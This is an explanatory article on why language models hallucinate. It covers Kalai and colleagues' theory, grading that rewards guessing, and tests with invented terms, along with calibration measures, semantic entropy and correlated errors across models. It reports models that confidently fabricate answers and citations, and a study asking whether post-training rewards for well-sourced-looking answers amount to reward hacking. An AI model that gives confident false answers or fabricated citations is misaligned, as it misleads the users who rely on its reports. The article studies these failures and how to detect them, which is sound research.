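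## Why models answer when they do not know

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Any one of these answers, seen alone, looks like a fact the model had learned. The model had certainly learned that a birthday question calls for a day and a month. A precise, unhedged answer is good evidence that the model has learned what form an answer should take, but weak evidence that it has learned the fact.

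*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains the guessing in two steps. Training a base model to predict text produces some false statements, even if every statement in the text is true. Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining. The paper, published in *Nature*, revises a September 2025 preprint and adds experiments.

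### Generating statements and sorting them

A base model learns from text that has no labels marking statements as true or false. Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They imagine a mixture that is half true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half plausible false ones, picked at random. Any language model can sort this mixture by counting a statement as valid if the probability it gives the statement is above a certain threshold.

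Their theorem shows that a model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly. *V* is the set of valid statements, *E* is the set of plausible false ones, and the threshold for sorting is 1/|*E*|. The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when plausible false statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up. So the rate of false output is at least about twice the rate of sorting errors, minus two corrections that are often small.

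The factor of two appears because true statements make up only half of the mixture. Suppose the model wrongly rejects true statements that make up 30% of real text. Those statements are 15% of the mixture, so the sorting error is at least 15%. A calibrated model gives about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Nearly all of that goes to false statements, because the true ones are few and each has a tiny probability.

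A birthday that never appears in the training text is an extreme case. Suppose the model gives each of the 365 possible dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. The true date is half of the mixture, so the sorting error is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365, also 99.7%.

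Base models rarely misspell words or leave brackets open, because spelling and brackets follow patterns that a model can learn. In a post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the limits of such learning with the task of labelling photographs of pets. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture, however many examples it sees.

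### Facts that appear only once

The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues, who use the term, expect a base model to answer at least about 20% of birthday questions falsely.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appear only once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about a fifth. So when 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday the text never gives. A model that names a date for these people will almost always be wrong. The 20% applies to all birthday questions, and the birthdays that appear only once are used only to estimate how many facts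 are missing.

The exact bound subtracts several terms from the singleton rate *sr*. For *N* training examples and dates with 364 wrong options, it holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples, the third term alone lowers the bound by almost 12 percentage points, and the minimum falls to about 8%. The minimum is therefore close to 20% only for very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly the singleton rate, so for large collections the bound is close to the best possible.

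The theory fits several results. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because those facts appear often in training data. GPT-4 also made fewer errors on prominent court cases than on obscure ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

Models are notorious for fabricating academic references, but these errors are harder to attribute to singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data. A published article is usually listed in many places, such as its author's web page and other articles' reference lists, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. They give a similar explanation for DeepSeek-V3's failure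 to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and counts correctly.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that questions come from the same mix of subjects as the text. Neither is true in practice, so Kalai and colleagues expect real base models to do worse than the bound. The singleton version also assumes that facts are arbitrary, meaning that no answer helps predict another. This assumption fits birthdays well but boiling points less well, because a model can estimate a compound's boiling point from those of similar compounds.

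The bound is informative only when δ is small, and ordinary base training tends to make it small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would make the model fit the text better, and training favours such changes.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and the theorem allows this because such a model has a large δ. A more useful program could also avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and abstaining on everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can change calibration, as it did with GPT-4, and then the theorem may no longer rule out an error rate of zero. In a talk on this work, co-author Santosh Vempala said that post-training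 could in principle remove hallucinations completely.

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), another well-known proof, by Xu and colleagues in 2024, shows that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. They define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one, so an abstention would presumably count too. Their proof is therefore compatible with the previous result. A model can avoid false answers by leaving some questions unanswered, even though no model can answer everything correctly.

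### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a false answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point more, on average, than "I don't know". A model that guesses at 3,650 birthdays it doesn't know will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and will finish about 10 points ahead of an otherwise identical model that abstains.

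Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, but a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing false statements.

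Developers use such scores to choose training data, training methods and which models to release. Kalai and colleagues argue that this favours models that guess. Their argument is plausible, but it is about developers' incentives, and they did not measure how much of any model's guessing results from this pressure.

The OpenAI post illustrates the problem by comparing o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, whose SimpleQA results appeared earlier. The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy, so a leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank it first, even though it gave almost three times as many false answers.

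### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The test's designer picks a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a false answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than the threshold.

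For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. On average, a model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. With a 70% chance it loses 0.2 points, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, apparently by mistake, since 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.) AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

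Researchers have long used penalties for errors, but it is less common to tell the model what the penalty is, as the proposal suggests. A model given this information can guess when there is no penalty for errors and hold back when the penalty is high. Otherwise, a cautious model will do best under some scoring rules and a bold one under others.

In a new SimpleQA run, Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and o4-mini the questions twice, first with no scoring rule and then with instructions saying that abstaining would earn no points and that they should always guess.

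| Model | Instruction | Correct | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first run came from caution, not from knowing less. Guessing gave it about 6 more correct answers and 56 more false ones per 100 questions, which means only about one in ten of the answers it had held back was right.

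But stating the penalty is not enough to make models cautious. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated confidence thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. So when a user asks a model to answer only if it is 75% sure, its answer is not necessarily 75% likely to be right.

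### Terms that do not exist

Questions about things that don't exist are a direct test of whether a model answers when it doesn't know, because it can't have learned the answer. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 fake ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", "contempt bonis" and the "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any combination that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each remaining item existed, what it meant, and when or where it arose.

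The study's "hallucination rate" is the share of all questions that the model answers as if the item were real. The table gives this rate for two of Google's models on a subset of invented terms from medicine, science and law.

| Question about an invented term | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 3% | 6% |
| What does it mean? | 33% | 42% |
| When did it arise? | 12% | 14% |
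| Where did it arise? | 16% | 27% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released in 2026, usually identified invented terms when asked directly whether they were real, but explained them 42% of the time when asked what they meant. The wording matters because asking what a term means implies that it exists. A confident definition is therefore poor evidence that a technical term is real. The model did worse than its predecessor on all four questions about these terms, but better on invented names of events and places.

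Some answers about what an invented term means may be less serious errors than they look. A reader who knows that levamisole is a drug could reasonably take "levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, to mean a skin inflammation caused by that drug. The date or place of an invented event can't be inferred in this way, yet Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, placed the nonexistent Delta Air train crash in North Tarrytown, New York.

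People ask about rare terms more often than invented ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models abstained on invented terms, on real terms that appeared at most 15 times in the document collection, and on common terms that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subset, abstention on invented terms correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare terms and at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. This suggests that models respond to rare terms much as they do to invented ones, which supports the idea that guessing is most common where training text is scarce. The correlation doesn't show that answers about rare terms are false as often as answers about invented ones, because rare terms have correct definitions.

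Specialist training gave mixed results. MedGemma, a medical version of a small Gemma model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version. But SaulLM, a legal model based on Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral 7B. A lawyer therefore can't assume that a model trained on legal text is better at recognising invented legal terms.

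### The cost of abstaining too often

One objection to rewarding abstention is that people ask questions because they want answers. GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, and a product that abstained that often might lose its users to a rival that answered more. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test that includes one is less like ordinary use.

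Models that abstain also give fewer correct answers. Kalai and colleagues had the four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when no scoring rule was stated. The false-answer rates are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct, before and after | False, before and after |
|---|---|---|
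| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But for every 10 correct answers it removed, it also removed at least 19 false ones (the figure for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained the least). The check is therefore worthwhile with any of the four models if a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. This would usually be true of a drug dose, but may not be true of a suggested search term, which the user can try out in seconds.

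A model can also abstain when it should answer. In Jung and Gonen's study, the models that did best on invented terms also tended to abstain more often on common, real ones, so part of their success came from general caution. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions closely and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them. In one, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted the invented Delta Air train crash, but then described a Delta plane grounded by a derailment near Atlanta airport, which Jung and Gonen also marked as invented.

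### Rival explanations and tests of the theory

Better knowledge may reduce errors more than better grading would. Most of the fall in false answers among the top models since 2025 came from models knowing more, and retrieval can supply facts a model never learned. Jung and Gonen noticed that chat products with web search often abstained on invented terms, probably because the search found nothing. Kalai and colleagues accept that search helps, but point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. Search also can't answer some questions, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. More knowledge would leave models with fewer questions to guess on, but grading would still affect how they handle those.

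A model can also be wrong about something it knows. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. In their example, a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" leads a model to choose Einstein over Enrico Fermi, because special relativity is closely associated with Einstein. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% depending on the model and its settings. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. The questions were designed to mislead models, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the results show that missing knowledge and a habit of guessing don't explain every false answer.

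Vempala called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical", and it did not test chat models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested one of the theory's implications by comparing three open base models with versions of the same models from successive stages of post-training. The models answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, some of which had no real source to cite. When the prompt asked for citations, the share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models but fell from 9% to under 1% in the base models. Asking for a longer answer produced a much smaller rise, so length doesn't explain the effect.

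The base models' low fabrication rates don't show that they were more careful, because they rarely cited anything. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure but real sources, and it didn't. He concludes that rewards for answers that look well sourced may be the cause, but that this isn't proven, since models that were only following the instruction to cite would behave the same way. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model under different rewards.

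Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that the transformer, the type of network behind these models, only continues patterns in text and has no internal way to tell whether it knows a fact. On this view, rewards can teach a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. GPT-5-mini's results count against the strong form of this claim, since about nine in ten of the answers it withheld would have been false. So do the results of the Gemini 4 models that gave false answers to only 4% of the AA-Omniscience questions they did not answer correctly.

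Ackermann and Emanuilov's own remedy is a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. This is good evidence for outside checking where a reliable database covers the question, but many domain questions have no such database. The result also doesn't show that changing the rewards would fail.

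## Asking the model how sure it is, and asking again

GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA suggest that a model can have some usable signal about which of its answers are unreliable. A user can look for the same signal without consulting an outside source, either by asking the model how confident it is or by asking the question again, of the same model or a different one, to see whether the answer changes.

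### How to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. One answer can't show this, because an answer given 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. Testers therefore collect many answers and group them by confidence, as in this invented example of 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
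| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b \rvert$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total. The example gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 15, or 15.5 points. This model is overconfident in every group, but a user with the table could correct for that by reading "95%" as 80%.

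A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't help identify wrong answers. If the model had given 68% confidence to all 100 answers, its calibration error would be zero, because 68 of them are correct, but right and wrong answers would have the same confidence score. Researchers also report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

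### Internal probabilities and stated confidence

One measure of a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question is the probability it gives each letter, A to D, of being the next token. Researchers with access can read these probabilities. OpenAI plotted them against the share of correct answers for GPT-4 on part of MMLU. The base model's probabilities generally matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after post-training, which may reward a confident guess.

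Most people never see these probabilities, because chat products don't display them. They are also harder to interpret when the model writes a sentence instead of choosing a letter. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word is likely to follow the ones before it, so the token probabilities can be high even though the statement is false.

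Users can get a model's *stated confidence*, the percentage or phrase it writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates this token by token, like the rest of its answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. This improvement is less impressive given that post-training had already made GPT-4's internal probabilities less well calibrated.

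A model's internal activity may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, which is almost unrelated to the signal behind stated confidence. The researchers reduced the calibration error by reading the accuracy signal and adjusting the model's activity so that the stated confidence matched it. Users of commercial chat products can't do this because they don't have access to the model's internals.

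### How far to trust a stated percentage

Xiong and colleagues asked several models to answer eight sets of questions, including one on professional law, and to give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as people do when they say how confident they are.

| Model | Calibration error, average | Calibration error, law | AUROC, average | AUROC, law |
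|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38 points | 44 points | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 18 points | 17 points | 0.63 | 0.61 |

GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5, but the confidence percentages it gave were only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-4 got 93.6% right when told to reason step by step, and it gave 100% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error was therefore only 6.4 points, but there was no way to tell from the percentages which answers were wrong.

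Wei and colleagues later found that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, also tended to rise with stated confidence, though calibration still had much room to improve. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) reports the same pattern on software development questions for every model tested, and all of them were overconfident. A developer could sensibly check the low-confidence answers first, but can't assume that nine in ten answers given with "90%" confidence are correct.

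The leading models of early 2026 did better on a test by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*. They asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model gave an answer and a percentage. The researchers scored them with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

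$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

| Model or comparison | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
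| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses, each given 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guessed at random and said so. Flash-Lite scored by far the worst despite being one of the newest, so a recent model is not necessarily well calibrated. Opus 4.6, by contrast, was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question.

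These Brier scores reflect knowledge as well as calibration, so the random guesser in the table scores far worse than Opus despite being perfectly calibrated. The human comparison is weak because it rests on one volunteer who had internet access but only a minute per question. Few of the questions resemble those that people ask a lawyer or a doctor.

The results on SimpleQA's open questions are less encouraging. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models to answer only if they were at least 75% sure, all four did worse than if they had abstained every time. A model's stated confidence is therefore more useful for comparing its answers with each other than for estimating the probability that a particular answer is right.

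### How semantic entropy works

A model that doesn't know an answer may give a different one each time. Asking several times can expose this, as long as differently worded answers with the same meaning count as one. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford developed a measure for this, *semantic entropy*, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

The method starts by asking the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. "24.8 million Btu per short ton" and "Coke yields about 24.8 million Btu a ton" would belong together as answers to the coke question, but "28.0" would not. The last step measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

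$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here *p* with the subscript *c* is the share of answers in group *c*. Suppose seven of ten answers are 24.8, two are 28.0 and one is 26.5. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be zero if all ten answers were the same, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten were different. A developer can set an entropy threshold above which the system warns the user or abstains.

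This version only counts answers, so it works without internal probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, whose probabilities weren't available at the time. Their main version weights each answer by its probability, but the two performed about equally well.

One of their examples is a question about what the protein STARD10 does. It transports lipids (fats), but Llama 2 first answered that it regulates a cell-signalling pathway. When asked again, the model described a role in the cell's internal skeleton, then one in the production of reproductive cells, then one in fat metabolism in the liver. A nonspecialist could believe any one of these answers, but the disagreement among the four shows that the model was guessing.

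The method averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one set on the life sciences. This means that, given one right answer and one wrong one, it would rate the wrong one as more doubtful about four times in five. The best alternative scored 0.70. The models tested were open models from 2023 with at most 70 billion parameters, so the figure may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

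Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by covering different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 moderately well-known people. They split the texts into 150 factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions several times. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

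The grouping can make a correct answer look uncertain. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and counted the difference as uncertainty, although 1998 was the correct year.

A user can do a rough version by hand by asking the same question in several new chats. In the same chat, the model would read its first answer as part of the conversation and might continue from it. In Xiong and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, agreement among five answers had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for confidence stated once. The score rose most in arithmetic, from 0.55 to 0.93, but only from 0.52 to 0.66 in professional law.

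### Cheaper and broader detectors

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and many later papers are about reducing that computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes small classifiers that estimate it from the network's internal activity, without repeated sampling.

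A newer method uses the token probabilities from a single answer. The Calibrated Entropy Score in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average uncertainty over the answer's tokens with the highest uncertainty at any one token. Across ten models and eight question sets, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several answers. A developer who can see token probabilities may therefore have little reason to pay for ten answers, but a user with only a chat window still has to repeat the question.

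*BEACON* (2026) describes a detector that combines semantic entropy with 30 other inputs, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Its best run reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on the same benchmark. The detector's own developers made this comparison, so it may favour BEACON. But the drop from 0.79 to 0.595 for the same basic method suggests that a detector's score on one set of questions and models may not carry over to another.

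### Errors that a model repeats

Asking again can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers give the same wrong heating value, they form one group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a misconception learned from the training text.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) sampled ten answers per question from a small Llama 3 model and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical all ten times. To address this, the paper proposes further training that makes the model vary its answers more when it is uncertain.

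Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Llama and Qwen models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's top answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors. So asking again should catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

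Tan and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy detects each kind of error in four models. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones, which is no better than chance. This is almost true by definition, because a self-consistent error looks at least as certain as any correct answer. More surprisingly, methods that don't rely on repetition also did worse on self-consistent errors, including classifiers that read the network's internal activity.

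*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that a model can give the same answer to a hard question repeatedly and still often be wrong. Participants in a graduate computer science course asked GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions each multiple-choice question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its most frequent answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so the error rate was only about four percentage points lower when agreement was strong.

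The result is partly due to the test. The questions are very hard, some of the answer keys may be wrong, and most of the prompts didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 39% when it didn't. In a smaller trial on 48 of the questions, 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's high-agreement answers were wrong, as were 36% of those from the larger Claude Opus 4.7.

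Some of the agreement came from the model repeating an answer's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same content in only 56% of cases. Changing how a question is presented can therefore reveal uncertainty that exact repetition misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that some rewording or other change of settings would correct from errors that persist whatever the prompt. But rewording isn't always the better test. With GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues got a slightly lower average AUROC from paraphrased questions (0.69) than from exact repetition (0.73).

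### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these studies repeat a question within a short period, but a chatbot's answer can also change over days or weeks. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this in 2026 by asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact staff marked the responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

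The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the sensitive subjects. In a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The other recurring faults are harder to find by asking again. Chatbots sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current, and several stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

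A chatbot that has missed a change in the rules may give the same outdated answer every day. If its answer changes from one day to the next, at least one version was probably wrong, unless the facts changed too. But the change doesn't show which version to believe. The later answer could be better because the company has updated the product, or it could be worse because the same model's answers vary.

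### What a second model's agreement is worth

Another model may have learned different facts, so it could catch an error that the first one always repeats. The value of its agreement depends on how often it agrees with wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a second model agrees with 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones:

| First model's answer | Second model agrees | Second model disagrees | Total |
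|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The two models agree on 86 answers, and 10 of those are wrong. Agreement has lowered the chance of error from 20% to about 12%. Disagreement is much more informative, because 10 of the 14 disputed answers are wrong, or 71%. In general, if *e* is the share of wrong answers and the second model agrees with a share *r* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones, then

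$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{e\,w}{e\,w + (1-e)\,r}$$

The chance of error after agreement depends heavily on *w*, the share of wrong answers that the second model agrees with. If *w* were 10%, that chance would be under 3%. If *w* were 80%, it would be 17%, hardly lower than before.

### How often models make the same mistake

On multiple-choice questions, models make the same mistakes far more often than chance predicts. Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly. If the second model is also wrong on 80% of the first model's errors, *w* is about 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, close to the figure in the example.

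Asking a model from another company helps only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were somewhat more likely to share mistakes, but so were more accurate models, even from different companies. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 science questions. Both got 14 wrong, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those.

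Open questions may be different, because there are many more ways to be wrong. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model made that mistake every time. This is compatible with the result from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong and required only one matching answer from each. Tan and colleagues' result suggests that when models agree on an exact figure or name without being given options, their agreement is stronger evidence than when they pick the same multiple-choice option.

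Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two causes of shared error. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' text answers, both accept 2.1%, four times as many. A very different but less accurate checker can still be worse than a similar, more accurate one. In tests on 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The 37% came from a test that paired each false claim with a true opposite, so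 false claims were far more common than in most chat answers.

Adding more models brings diminishing returns. In the worked example, a third model that agreed with 95% of the right answers and half of the ten remaining wrong ones would lower the chance of error from 12% to about 6%. But models tend to share the errors that are left after the first comparison. If the third model agreed with nine of the ten wrong answers, the chance of error would still be about 11%.

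Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them were wrong on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or about 5%, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. On GPQA Diamond questions without answer options, every model was wrong on the same 12.7%. Where answers could be checked, combining models rarely beat the best single one.

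*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. Agreement that strong could come from a shared misconception or from an error in the answer key.

Gorbett and colleagues describe another check that needs no outside source, asking about a claim and its opposite in separate chats. If a model agrees in one chat that 61 is less than 72 and in another that 61 is greater than 72, a user can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check can't distinguish it from a model that is right.

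## Checking an answer against sources

Asking again can't expose an error that a model makes every time, and a second model may make the same one. The other option is to compare the answer with a document that no chat model wrote. For an answer with citations, the check has five steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Find out whether each cited source exists.
3. Open the source.
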